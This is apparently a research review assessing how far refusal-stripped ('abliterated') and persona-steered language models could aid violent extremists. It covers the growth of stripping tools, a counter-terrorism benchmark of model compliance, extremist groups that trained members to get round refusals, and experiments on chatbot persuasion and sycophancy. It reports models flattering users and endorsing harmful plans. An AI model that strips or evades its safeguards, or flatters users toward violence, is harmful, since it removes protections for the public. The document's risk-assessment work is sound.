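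*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested whether removing refusal has side effects. Two models, each with and without refusal removed, predicted whether Polish share prices would rise or fall. The experiment covered 60 companies over 18 weeks and produced 21,600 predictions. The original models never refused the task, so any difference between the versions had to be a side effect of the removal.

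Both stripped models were more optimistic than the originals, predicting a rise more often by 12.2 percentage points in one case and 7.4 in the other. They also used fewer words of doubt when they had to criticise their own decisions. On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence fell by 0.008 in one model and rose by 0.109 in the other. None of the models, stripped or original, showed any skill at picking shares.

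The result on optimism is the most reliable, because Fafuła had registered that prediction before collecting the data. Fafuła chose the list of doubt words only afterwards, and another registered prediction, about low confidence, failed. Both stripped models came from the same maker and were tested on only one kind of task. A stripped model's optimism about shares is weak evidence that it would encourage someone planning an attack.

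The finding matters more for research, because a scientist who treats a stripped model as the original minus its refusals may be studying a model with different inclinations. The files can also differ in other ways. Fafuła had to discard and repeat a whole run because one stripped model came with an outdated file that garbled its instructions.

### What caused the growth

Models stripped of their refusals existed before the paper. The blog post *what does abliteration actually cost* traces them back to at least 2023, when a developer released a model trained on conversations with the refusals deleted. Some hostile models were made without refusal removal. Lin and colleagues describe an application that imitates Adolf Hitler, built by training a small base model on Hitler's speeches, books and letters. It answered nearly all of 192 hateful or Hitler-related requests.

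Another programmer soon turned the paper's method into a software library. Sokhansanj found that the number of modified models grew fastest in the second half of 2024, just after publication. The paper may have contributed to that growth, but the timing also fits Sokhansanj's preferred explanation, that growth follows the release of popular new open-weight models.

A year after publication, abliteration was still a minority method. Lin and colleagues attributed 1,620 models to training on uncensored data, about three times as many as the 548 they attributed to abliteration. Their broad definition may inflate the first number, but NCITE's contrasting finding less than a year later still suggests that something changed.

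Automation is the most likely cause of the rise in models stripped of their refusals. Stripping a model used to require some knowledge of its internal workings, but in November 2025 a programmer released a tool that does the whole job automatically. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original stripped models a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. One account used the tool on models from 72 families in 79 days.

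The tool explains only part of the increase. It accounted for about 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share is applied to the monthly average of 338, about 183 models a month were made with the tool and 155 in other ways, which is still well above the earlier 22-month average of 89. Monthly output rose by 249, so the tool could account for at most about three-quarters of the rise. The true share is probably lower, because some of the tool's users would otherwise have removed refusals by hand, and output had probably already risen above the 22-month average by the time the tool appeared.

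10a Labs attributes the growth in applications to a different cause, easier installation. It found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that run on stripped models or recommend them. About 30 a month appeared in mid-2024, and between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, before the tool existed, as it became easy to install a compressed model on a home computer in one step. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention the service that made this possible, while 14% mention a direct download from Hugging Face. The developer of the model family used in 30% of the applications had already released a model without refusals in 2023, so much of this growth might have happened without the 2024 paper. However, 10a Labs infers the cause from timing, and better models arrived over the same period.

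Companies have also become involved. One commissioned a stripped model from the same developer and sells online access to stripped models. Volunteers then made 73 copies of the commissioned model.

As open-weight models improve, people can do more with versions whose safeguards have been removed, whatever the removal method. Stokel-Walker reports that when Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a recent open-weight model, on known weaknesses in web browsers, the model produced working attacks in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, with its safeguards removed, it complied with every harmful request. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) finds that safeguards are not consistently harder to remove from newer models than from their predecessors, and cautions that a model that complies with a request may not be able to carry it out well.

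### Why the counts measure neither users nor harm

The number of repositories is a poor measure of use, because a repository may have no users. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) reports that only 2.24% of all models on Hugging Face have a link to a public application on the site. The rest may still be in use, since people can also run models privately.

Download counts are a closer measure of use, though they can overstate or understate it. Sokhansanj notes that Hugging Face does not publish downloads per person. Someone who runs a model on a newly rented computer every day may download it every day. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) notes that the public figures are less precise than the site's internal data, from which the researchers had removed duplicates.

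Download counts can also understate use, because one download can serve many people. Lin and colleagues describe an erotic role-play service with over 14,000 active users that ran two models with refusal removed under new names. Its operator may have downloaded each model once. Hugging Face's figures also exclude downloads from other sites.

The repositories in Sokhansanj's study had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total, compared with 38.4 million for one popular unmodified model. Twenty of the 1,303 accounts received 85.8% of the study's downloads. Thousands of stripped models could therefore disappear without most users noticing, and one more model from a leading account could reach a large audience.

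To infer harm from use, researchers would need to know what people do with the answers, but stripped models usually run on private computers where no one else can see the conversation. Studies of public applications give some indication of what people use the models for, but none of them counts victims, and their results depend on how the researchers define "malicious". 10a Labs classed 25% of its 1,643 applications as malicious, including tools for hacking and fraud. Lin and colleagues classed 14 of 229 (6%) as malicious, all of them for sexual role-play or storytelling.

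### How well the forecast held up

Arditi and colleagues compared refusal removal with further training, and by that comparison the forecast was reasonable. In 2024, a skilled person could already remove a model's refusals, and people without such skills could download a model with its refusals removed. Earlier researchers had also found related directions, and two members of the team had posted early experiments on refusal in 2023. Another group would probably have published something similar before long, though nobody can say how soon.

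In their forecast, Arditi and colleagues assessed the cost of using the method by hand but did not consider what others would build with it. Its larger effect came through an automated tool that appeared 17 months later and lets people without expertise remove refusals from a model themselves. The tool probably matters even more to people who only download modified models, because a few enthusiasts can now remove refusals from each new open-weight model soon after its release. In 2023 these users were limited to the models that someone had made the effort to retrain.

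In the formula for added harm, the method raised p₁ − p₀ only a little for skilled people. The automated tool raised it more for everyone else, and free distribution may have increased N, the number who try. Alan Woodward, a security expert whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, similarly distinguishes a determined criminal who removes a model's refusals alone from a website that offers such models to everybody. Arditi's view now seems less settled than the 2024 statement, since he told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

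"Marginally" described the method fairly in 2024 but was too weak for what people had made of it by 2026. The claim that the method would not substantially alter the overall risk is still unverified because no one has measured how much harm models with refusal removed cause, or how much they would have caused without the paper. The warning about more capable models has proved right, at least for cyberattacks.

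Publishing a persona vector may not have the same consequences. Refusal removal spread because many people wanted it, mostly for reasons unconnected with violence. Lin and colleagues found 3,446 models advertised for sexual or otherwise explicit role-play, and only 238, about 2%, advertised for hateful or insulting speech. Few people would probably volunteer to package a vector for one violent movement. However, the large demand for role-play gives programmers a reason to make code that turns any description into a character easy to use, and extremists could then use the same software.

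## Whether violent extremists would use steered or stripped models

A violent extremist who could get a stripped model may still prefer an ordinary chatbot, which needs no setup and often answers anyway. A reviewer therefore needs to know how much more a stripped or steered model would help, and what violent extremists have used so far.

### What models answer when asked to help with terrorism

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) announced the first results of the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which tests how far language models will assist terrorists. The organisation, a London non-profit that works against terrorist activity online, sent almost 2,500 requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The requests covered 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of misuse in its catalogue, so each model gave about 90 answers, or three to four for each kind tested. In some requests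 the user declared a harmful purpose, in some the user gave no purpose, and in others the user claimed to be a researcher. Each test consisted of one question in English and one answer, and the testers did not argue with refusals or try to trick the model.

The benchmark also measures uplift, the help a model gives beyond what a person could get from ordinary public sources. The testers used software to run equivalent web searches, gathered what a competent person would have found, and graded the difference between that and the model's answer.

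About a third of the answers gave usable uplift. Models refused outright 57% of the time, and in another 15% of cases they opened with a refusal but then supplied the content. They complied with 17% of requests when the user declared a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be doing research, although the technical content was the same. Two of the 27 models were stripped versions that outsiders had made and put online, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

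The averages include the two stripped models, which account for much of the 17%. The table estimates how often the other 25 complied, assuming that every model got the same number of requests and that the stripped models complied equally often whatever purpose the user gave.

| | Declared harmful purpose | Claimed research purpose |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 models, as reported | 17% | 42% |
| 25 intact models, estimated | 11% | 38% |
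| Two stripped models, average | 95% | 95% |
| Gain from stripping, in percentage points | 84 | 57 |

People planning an attack have good reason to lie about it, so the smaller gain is more realistic, though probably still too high. A real user can rephrase a refused question or try another chatbot, which raises the success rate with intact models, while stripped models have almost no room to improve. A single-question test therefore overstates how much stripping adds. Users can also start with a lenient model. Two unmodified models from the French company Mistral ranked at the bottom of the benchmark, alongside the stripped ones.

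The gain from stripping also depends on the subject, and is largest where developers have trained their models hardest to refuse. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of requests about several other kinds of weapon.

Two stripped models are too few to represent thousands, especially since stripped versions of the same model can vary widely in how often they comply. The launch statement also gives no figures for the unmodified versions of these two, which would be the best comparison. Adam Hadley, who heads Tech Against Terrorism, runs the benchmark, publicly argues that stripped models are a serious threat, and offers developers his organisation's help with testing. None of this makes the results wrong, but it is a reason for someone else to repeat the tests.

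Other researchers have at least found the same weakness in intact models. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) describes two earlier academic tests, one with 2,250 requests to five platforms and one with 3,840 prompts. Safeguards failed at meaningful rates in both. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* describes a separate test of commercial chatbots, in which even the most cautious one withheld practical help in only 49 of 72 cases, or about two-thirds.

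These tests are much less informative about persona vectors, because the requests were for practical help and a vector changes a model's character without adding to its knowledge. A vector would change results like these only if it also weakened refusals, as the compliant persona did in Zhong and Li's experiments.

### The dispute over efficiency and transformation

A model that answers more questions doesn't necessarily lead to more or worse attacks. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) argues that generative AI makes some terrorist activities more efficient without transforming them. It reduces two existing lists of features that attract violent groups to a technology, such as low cost, simplicity, reliability and ease of concealment, to three factors: what the technology can do, how easily terrorists can get and use it, and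 what effect it has.

They find that AI does well on the second of these, availability, because anyone can use a chatbot. On capability, they accept that AI speeds up propaganda and research on targets. But terrorists could already do such research from a laptop, and a model that makes things up can mislead them. New kinds of weapon would still require great skill. They are most doubtful about effect, because people tend to resist persuasion and a flood of machine-written text leaves less attention for any one message.

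Glazzard and colleagues also point to earlier false alarms. Political leaders warned in the 2000s of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, and later of devastating terrorist cyberattacks. Nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, while terrorists have killed people with knives and vehicles. In their view, terrorists adopt new communication technology early but mostly attack with whatever is cheap and easy to get.

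One argument from Glazzard and colleagues applies directly to extremist personas. A movement that relies on machine-written doctrine may lose legitimacy with its own supporters because they find the material inauthentic. They think this is especially likely among jihadists, who prize canonical religious authority and are unlikely to accept that an algorithm can speak for God. A vector that produces a jihadist preacher persona might therefore appeal least to jihadists themselves. There is some evidence that jihadists don't object to AI itself. *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* (Neves, 2026) reports that Islamic State's Khorasan branch told supporters in June 2025 that AI was a morally neutral tool and suggested which products to use. But supporters can use a chatbot for tasks such as translation without accepting religious instruction from it.

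The sceptical case has gaps, and Glazzard and colleagues point out some of them. Nobody has tested either of the lists they start from. They also call terrorist use of AI for research on targets "curiously under-researched". Only one of the 28 studies in a systematic review discussed how easier access to information benefits terrorists, and it did so only in passing. Evidence of serious misuse may therefore be lacking partly because few people have looked for it.

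Hadley agrees with nearly all of this reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if terrorists favour tools that are cheap, simple, adaptable and hard to detect, a stripped model on a private computer suits them almost perfectly. It leaves no record that a company can read, and there is no account for a provider to close.

Hadley's reply is convincing on concealment but less so on the other criteria. An ordinary chatbot is free or nearly free and works on a phone, so it is simpler to use than any model a user has to install. He also has in mind a stripped version of a leading model, but the largest open-weight models do not fit on home hardware. He acknowledges this and answers that somebody could run one as a paid service from a permissive country. But its customers would again have an account, a payment record and a provider that could read what they type. For now, someone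 who wants complete privacy has to accept a smaller and less capable model.

The two sides disagree less about the value of information than the dispute suggests. Hadley told DW (*Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*, 2026) that a determined person will eventually find most of the information, and that models change how quickly and easily they find it. He worries about people who used to lack the time or ability, and about chatbots that coach them. Rueben Dass, a researcher in Singapore whom DW also interviewed, expects AI to feature in many more attacks but not to make attacks more frequent or successful. Broekaert and Clarke likewise conclude that AI makes the more likely scenarios only moderately worse, though they add that small efficiencies can build up over time.

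The disagreement is about how much the chance of harm rises once a person has the behaviour, which is h₁ − h₀ in the formula for added harm. Nobody has measured this increase, and the benchmark cannot do so because it grades answers, not what people do with them.

### What attackers have used so far

In 2025, the United Kingdom's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation considered the threat from generative AI "purely theoretical" without further evidence of its use, according to Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’*. Such evidence has since emerged, and by July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism had recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths, though the count does not show that any of those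 deaths would have been avoided without AI.

Europol's *EU TE-SAT 2026* (2026) counts 45 terrorist attacks in the European Union in 2025, and ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), which uses a broader definition, counts 74 attacks and foiled plots in the United States. If every case in the tracker had come from those places in that year, they would be about a quarter of the total, so the real share of known cases is probably smaller. But attackers may have used AI in other cases where nobody found out or made it public.

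*The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026) discusses six of the cases individually. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), a research network that publishes short analyses, adds a foiled plot in Singapore in its list of confirmed cases.

| Case | AI product |
|---|---|
| Windsor Castle, 2021 | Replika, a commercial companion app |
| Las Vegas, 2025 | ChatGPT |
| Palm Springs, 2025 | A chatbot, not named |
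| Pirkkala, Finland, 2025 | ChatGPT |
| Tira, Israel, 2025 | A chatbot, not named |
| Singapore, 2025 | Generative AI, not named |
| Tumbler Ridge, Canada, 2026 | ChatGPT |

Four of the seven cases involved a named commercial product, and three involved one that the accounts don't name. None of the accounts mentions a stripped or steered model. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) similarly describes plotters turning to "freely available AI products". Broekaert and Webber keep a database of such plots, but its launch statement does not name the 11 tools it records, so a stripped model could be among them.

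The four products identified so far were all commercial, which suggests that stripped models are not the usual choice but is compatible with a sizeable minority of plotters using them. If half of all plotters who use AI used stripped models, four cases picked at random would all be commercial only about 6% of the time. If one in ten did, that would happen about 66% of the time. The four cases are not a random sample, however. Companies keep records that investigators can ask for, so a commercial chatbot is easier to identify afterwards than a private model.

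In most of these cases the attacker wanted information or help with planning. The clearest exception is the man who broke into Windsor Castle. He had exchanged about 5,000 messages with a chatbot that he treated as a partner and whose character came from an app anyone could install.

The best evidence on organised groups comes from a study by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, which HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises. She held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist movement that has split into two rival factions. They said that both factions had set up dedicated AI units and that foreign jihadists had trained selected commanders, in one faction between 2023 and 2025. The tools they listed were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes all six as commercially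 developed.

This is much more organised than the sceptics had assumed. Two months earlier, Glazzard and colleagues had called terrorist efforts low-stakes and limited in scale, and mentioned another scholar's impression that jihadists were not using generative AI at all. The new evidence does not refute their main argument, though. Juelich relied on former members' memories, and neither measured how much AI had improved the factions' abilities nor claimed that it had enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. The practical gains the members described would count as improvements in efficiency, no matter how deadly they were.

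The study offers mixed evidence on whether extremists would use stripped models. The factions paid for subscriptions, taught selected members to get round refusals, and moved to a new account when a company blocked the old one. A stripped model would have spared them this, yet nobody mentions one in the reported interviews. They may not have heard of such models, or the commercial ones may have been better and the refusals a minor nuisance. But a group that already has laptops, trainers and a reason to fear blocked accounts is also the most likely to switch. A private model would also work without an internet connection, which matters in a region where internet access is limited. Glazzard and colleagues note that only 13% of people in neighbouring Chad are online.

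### Signs of interest in stripped models and extremist characters

Extremists were discussing models without restrictions before anyone published the refusal direction. In January 2024, GNET (2024) described a 4chan user explaining how to train a model without ethical limits. More recently, 404 Media's *Founder of New Nazi Group The Base Instructs Followers* reported that the founder of The Base, a neo-Nazi group, had recommended an uncensored model to his followers, but found no evidence of what, if anything, they did with it. Neves reports Islamic State supporters asking one another for advice on "dark" language models.

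The most widely repeated example does not show that an extremist ran a stripped model in private. In its May 2026 article on stripped models, NPR mentioned a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building. The claim comes from *Extremist Content Online*, by the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit that monitors extremist groups. The original identifies "Uncensored AI" as an online service with free and paid versions. The service may well run a stripped model, since companies do sell access to such models. The user boasted that the paid version would give instructions for making explosives. The Counter Extremism Project could not get them from the free version, and nobody has confirmed that the paid version would have provided them.

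Fewer people want a model with an extremist character, but some of them have tried to build one. Small Wars Journal's *FuehrerLLM* (2026) describes an early-stage project to build a language model that would promote Nazi ideology, which Sarah Womer, an open-source intelligence analyst, discovered in February 2026. Neves found a chatbot that gives legal advice to sovereign citizens, who reject the authority of the state, and tailors it to their beliefs. The Hitler imitator that Lin and colleagues described is a third case of somebody building a model to suit an extreme or anti-government cause.

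These builders are the people most likely to want a published persona vector, but it is less clear that one would help them much. Enthusiasts willing to train a model, as the maker of the Hitler imitator was, have little need for a vector, and others can write a prompt instead.

Someone with technical skill could also supply a vector to extremists who have none. Neves finds extremists well behind cybercriminals in their use of AI but sees the two groups merging. Some people belong to both, and they use extremist channels to advertise ready-made AI tools for harassment and extortion. One such supplier could package a vector for hundreds of customers, so the average extremist's inability to run research code is only partly reassuring. The tools Neves describes find victims, expose their personal details or control malicious software. None offers an ideological persona, which suggests that customers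 are asking for other things.

### Why misuse of a vector could go unnoticed

None of these incident reports, case lists or studies of extremist forums mentions anyone using a published persona vector to make extremist material or plan violence. This is some evidence that such misuse is uncommon, but weak evidence that it has never happened.

The Tumbler Ridge case shows what a company can see when a person uses its service. According to Varga, who draws on press reports and lawsuits, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the attacker's account for planning gun violence in June 2025, about eight months before she killed eight people. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police, and she opened another. If she had used a private model, no company would have had an account to flag.

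Steering is even harder to detect than stripping. A piece of propaganda looks much the same whether its author used a prompt, further training or a vector. Police who seize a computer may find the model and perhaps saved conversations, but they would have to recognise a small file of numbers and know its purpose to learn that someone had steered the model. Persona vectors are also recent, and court cases often concern conduct from months or years before, so any use of them may not have reached court yet.

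Widespread use of persona vectors by extremists would probably have left some trace. Extremists discuss stripped models on forums that researchers can read, where they recommend products to each other and ask for help. Researchers should have started to report similar conversations about vectors if these had become popular. A handful of private users, or one careful propagandist, would leave no such trace.

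Extremists' current preference for commercial chatbots may not last, because it depends on how those chatbots behave. OpenAI now says it would report to the police an account like the one it closed in June 2025. If companies refuse more requests and report more users, the privacy of a stripped model will matter more relative to the convenience of a commercial chatbot. Better small models would also make stripped models more attractive. A reviewer can reasonably use current habits as a guide to the next year or so, but a published vector will still be available after those habits change.

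## Whether a model with an extremist persona could radicalise its users

Most attackers known to have used AI wanted information or help with planning, and a persona supplies neither. Any harm it adds must come mainly through its effect on people who read the model's words or talk to it. In the formula for added harm, this effect is part of h₁ − h₀, the rise in the chance of harm once someone has the chatbot. An operator could also use the chatbot to target people who hadn't sought it out.

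### Propaganda, persuasion and encouragement

A model with an extremist persona could write propaganda, which has an effect only if people read it and respond. It could persuade people towards beliefs they did not hold. It could also encourage someone who already leans towards violence by endorsing the idea. These effects require different evidence, because a model that writes a convincing pamphlet may still fail to influence a lonely person with a grudge in conversation.

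Radicalisation involves persuasion, encouragement or both. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a process in which beliefs become progressively more extreme, often with a growing willingness to endorse or commit violence. By this definition, a person can become more radical without becoming more violent.

Nearly all the experiments on people measure beliefs. Participants rate a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot for a few minutes and rate it again. A gain of ten points may mean someone went from mild doubt to uncertainty. Besides belief, an attack requires a target, a weapon and a readiness to face prison or death, which a rating scale doesn't measure. Attacks are so rare that even a large shift in opinion could leave their number almost unchanged.

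### The early warning about GPT-3

The first warnings concerned propaganda. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (September 2020), McGuffie and Newhouse tested GPT-3, then a new model from OpenAI. Their research centre had earlier spent 10 to 12 hours training its predecessor, GPT-2, on the manifestos of white supremacist killers, and the resulting model always sounded like a manifesto. GPT-3 needed only a few short examples in the prompt to produce similar text. When they asked it neutral questions about QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, it mostly gave factual answers. After they added three slanted questions and answers to the prompt, it answered the same questions like a QAnon believer.

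McGuffie and Newhouse concluded that extremists would probably succeed in using such models for recruitment if there were no safeguards. They wanted to judge how far the text could contribute to radicalisation, but they relied on their own reading of it and did not test its effect on anyone else. Their finding about what the models could produce has held up well, but testing their prediction about recruitment required experiments on readers. Those experiments came later and mostly concerned other beliefs.

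### Experiments on conspiracy beliefs

The best-known of these experiments tried to make people less extreme. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A chatbot then argued against that evidence for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. Belief fell by about 20%. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, the drop was 16.8 points out of 100 in the first experiment and 12.3 in the second. Two months later, the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again and found no measurable fading. Belief also fell among people who called the theory extremely important to them, but only by about 6 points.

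In 2026 *Science*, the journal that published the study, warned readers of inconsistencies in the data, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In September Costello and colleagues released corrected data, which reduced the number of people in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044 but left the 20% drop and its persistence in place. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments. The finding therefore looks sound, though its exact figures may change slightly.

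Later studies tested beliefs closer to extremism. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues (2025), in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one such theory. Their belief fell by 16% after the dialogues, according to a 2025 press release from the ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism and supported the research. About half the effect remained a month later, The Jerusalem Post reports. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of election fraud, and the strongest election deniers changed their minds most. Entrenched beliefs evidently respond to argument, so a chatbot might be able to strengthen them too.

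Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a chatbot could change belief in conspiracy theories among 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further to remove its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it.

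The second experiment is more useful for judging marginal risk because it used the ordinary GPT-4o. This model agreed to promote the theory as often as the altered one and raised belief by 11.9 points. Removing the safeguards therefore added less than two points, a difference that chance could explain. In a later experiment, three newer commercial models raised belief by 16 to 23 points, but GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory it was supposed to promote and lowered belief by 14 points. On this task, the choice of commercial model affected belief far more than removing the safeguards did.

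Several details make the result less alarming. In the first experiment, only 7% of people moved 40 points or more towards the theory when the chatbot argued for it, while 16% moved that far away when it argued against it. In the last experiment, participants also wrote mock social media posts, and hearing the chatbot argue for a theory had little effect on what they said they would share. Telling ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points, although an extremist would leave that instruction out.

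The experiments also cannot show how long the new beliefs would have lasted. After the final questions, the researchers debriefed everyone the chatbot had misled and had it correct its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief to almost 6 points below its starting level. Correcting the claims was the right thing to do, but it ended the experiment within the hour, and a real recruiter would not correct them.

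### Experiments on political opinions

Research on ordinary politics fills part of that gap. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. After a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained. A conversation was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, which suggests that a chatbot would persuade people better than propaganda it wrote.

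Models were most persuasive when they gave facts and evidence. Those told to supply information moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those simply told to be persuasive. Telling a model about the person it was talking to added less than one point. Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

A second study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had researched the issues beforehand. The models still moved opinion by 4.6 points more. Their replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it.

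| Study | What the chatbot tried to do | People | Average change | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Weaken a conspiracy belief | 2,044 | About 20% less belief | No measurable fading after two months |
| Rabb and colleagues | Weaken an antisemitic conspiracy belief | 1,224 | 16% less belief | About half left after a month |
| Costello and colleagues, 2026 | Strengthen or weaken a conspiracy belief, without safeguards | 1,092 | 13.6 points up or 12.1 down | Unknown for the rise, because researchers corrected it at once |
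| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Change a political opinion | 76,977 | 8.3 points with a plain instruction | 36% to 42% left after a month, for one model |

If persuasion depends on the volume of plausible claims, a persona vector is a poor tool for it. A vector adds no facts, and in Bas and Novak's tests steered replies were much less coherent than prompted ones. A model steered towards an extremist persona could well persuade fewer people than the same model prompted to argue the extremist case with evidence, though nobody has compared the two on human readers.

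Anyone who wants a persuasive model can use more effective methods. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose each reply. This method, which involved no persona, raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, about level with a much larger commercial model.

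### Persuading people and getting them to act

Changing what people think and getting them to act appear to be separate skills. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models urge 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions about issues such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations lasted about seven minutes and raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

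The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. Supplying facts about the issue changed opinions more than almost any other approach but produced the smallest gain in signatures, 16.2 points. A mixture of all the approaches, including emotional appeals and concrete planning, produced the largest gain, 23.7 points.

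Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among those who already had. The people a chatbot most easily moves to act may therefore be those whose opinions it barely changes. This is worrying for anyone concerned about violence, because a study that measures only opinions would miss these people.

Still, signing a petition takes only a minute and an email address, and it is legal and respectable. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the behaviours they measured as fairly undemanding, and they paid people to talk to the chatbot, which a recruiter could seldom do. The study shows that a short conversation can prompt a willing person to take a small action, but it does not estimate how far a conversation could overcome fear, conscience or the prospect of arrest.

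### What flattery does

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared flattering chatbots with disagreeable ones that challenged the user. Its three experiments covered 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. Brief conversations with a flattering chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while those with a disagreeable one made them less extreme and less certain. People preferred the flattering chatbots and saw them as unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

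Rathje and colleagues separated two parts of flattery and found that one-sided facts explained why attitudes became more extreme, while validation explained why people enjoyed the conversation. Validation may therefore bring people back for more one-sided facts without itself making them more extreme.

Ordinary chatbots already flatter their users a lot. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deception or illegal conduct. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single exchange with a flattering model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict. These conflicts were quarrels between acquaintances, far less serious than terrorism, but people who attack others also often feel that they have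 been wronged and are entirely in the right.

### Conversations between simulated people

Only one of these experiments measured whether radicalisation went as far as accepting violence, and it had no human participants. Seckin and colleagues built 3,309 simulated people from real respondents' answers to an American social survey. A small open-weight model played each one, and a second copy of the model tried to make that character's beliefs more extreme over 30 turns. Every five turns, the researchers asked the character how important those beliefs were, how it felt about people who disagreed, how much money and time it would give, and whether it would support violent protest or go to war.

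The second copy either promoted a belief the character considered unimportant or reinforced one that was already important to it. Both approaches raised every measure above its level in neutral conversations, but reinforcement had the stronger effect throughout. Promoting an unimportant belief raised support for violent protest only slightly, and the increase appeared after about ten turns. Reinforcing a belief also strengthened related beliefs and left unrelated ones fairly stable, so the characters were not simply giving higher numbers to every question.

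No tactic was best on all measures, and flattery, emotional support and unverified claims each did better on some than on others. Criticising opponents produced the greatest commitment of time and acceptance of violence, though some of the simulated speakers confused supporters with opponents. The main result was at least in the same direction with two other open-weight models.

The best reason not to apply these results to people is the content of the beliefs. One character held that time outdoors improves well-being, and another that retirement enhances quality of life. The unimportant beliefs included the view that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. Hardly anyone would fight for such beliefs, however long a chatbot flattered them. If simulated people become more willing to do so, the measure reflects something other than human radicalisation.

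A model playing a person writes whatever seems to fit the conversation so far, so an escalating conversation makes an escalating reply more likely. Promising money or agreeing to fight has no consequences for the model. It also has no friends to argue with it between turns, and it cannot lose interest and leave. Small changes in wording affected the answers too, and rephrasing the question about war seems to have triggered the model's safeguards. Seckin and colleagues say that AI agents are not models of humans and that their study concerns the vulnerability of AI agents.

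The human evidence only partly agrees with the simulation. In the petition experiments, action also rose most among people who already sympathised, but opinions moved most among those who did not. The comparison is loose because considering a belief unimportant is different from rejecting it. A simulation like this can suggest which conversations are worth testing on people, but it cannot supply a value for h₁ − h₀.

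### Hostile characters and friendly ones

Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, told NPR that he worries less about the information stripped models provide than about how they encourage users. He described a "bubbly persona" that greets a plan to build a bomb as a great idea, and asked his interviewer to imagine its effect on somebody with no other social connection. He raised this concern after watching demonstrations, and nobody has measured the effect he fears. But the Windsor Castle intruder's attachment to his chatbot suggests that such a situation is not far-fetched.

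Continued use may also deepen a user's isolation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports this effect over time from a chatbot that only agrees with its users and supports their reasoning. If this also happens to people who are already isolated, they would lose some of the friends and relatives who might otherwise talk them out of an attack.

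The character Hunter described is not an extremist. It has no doctrine or enemies, and it would praise a harmless plan just as warmly. An agreeable model might therefore be more dangerous than an openly extremist one, and if so, reviewers should worry about different vectors.

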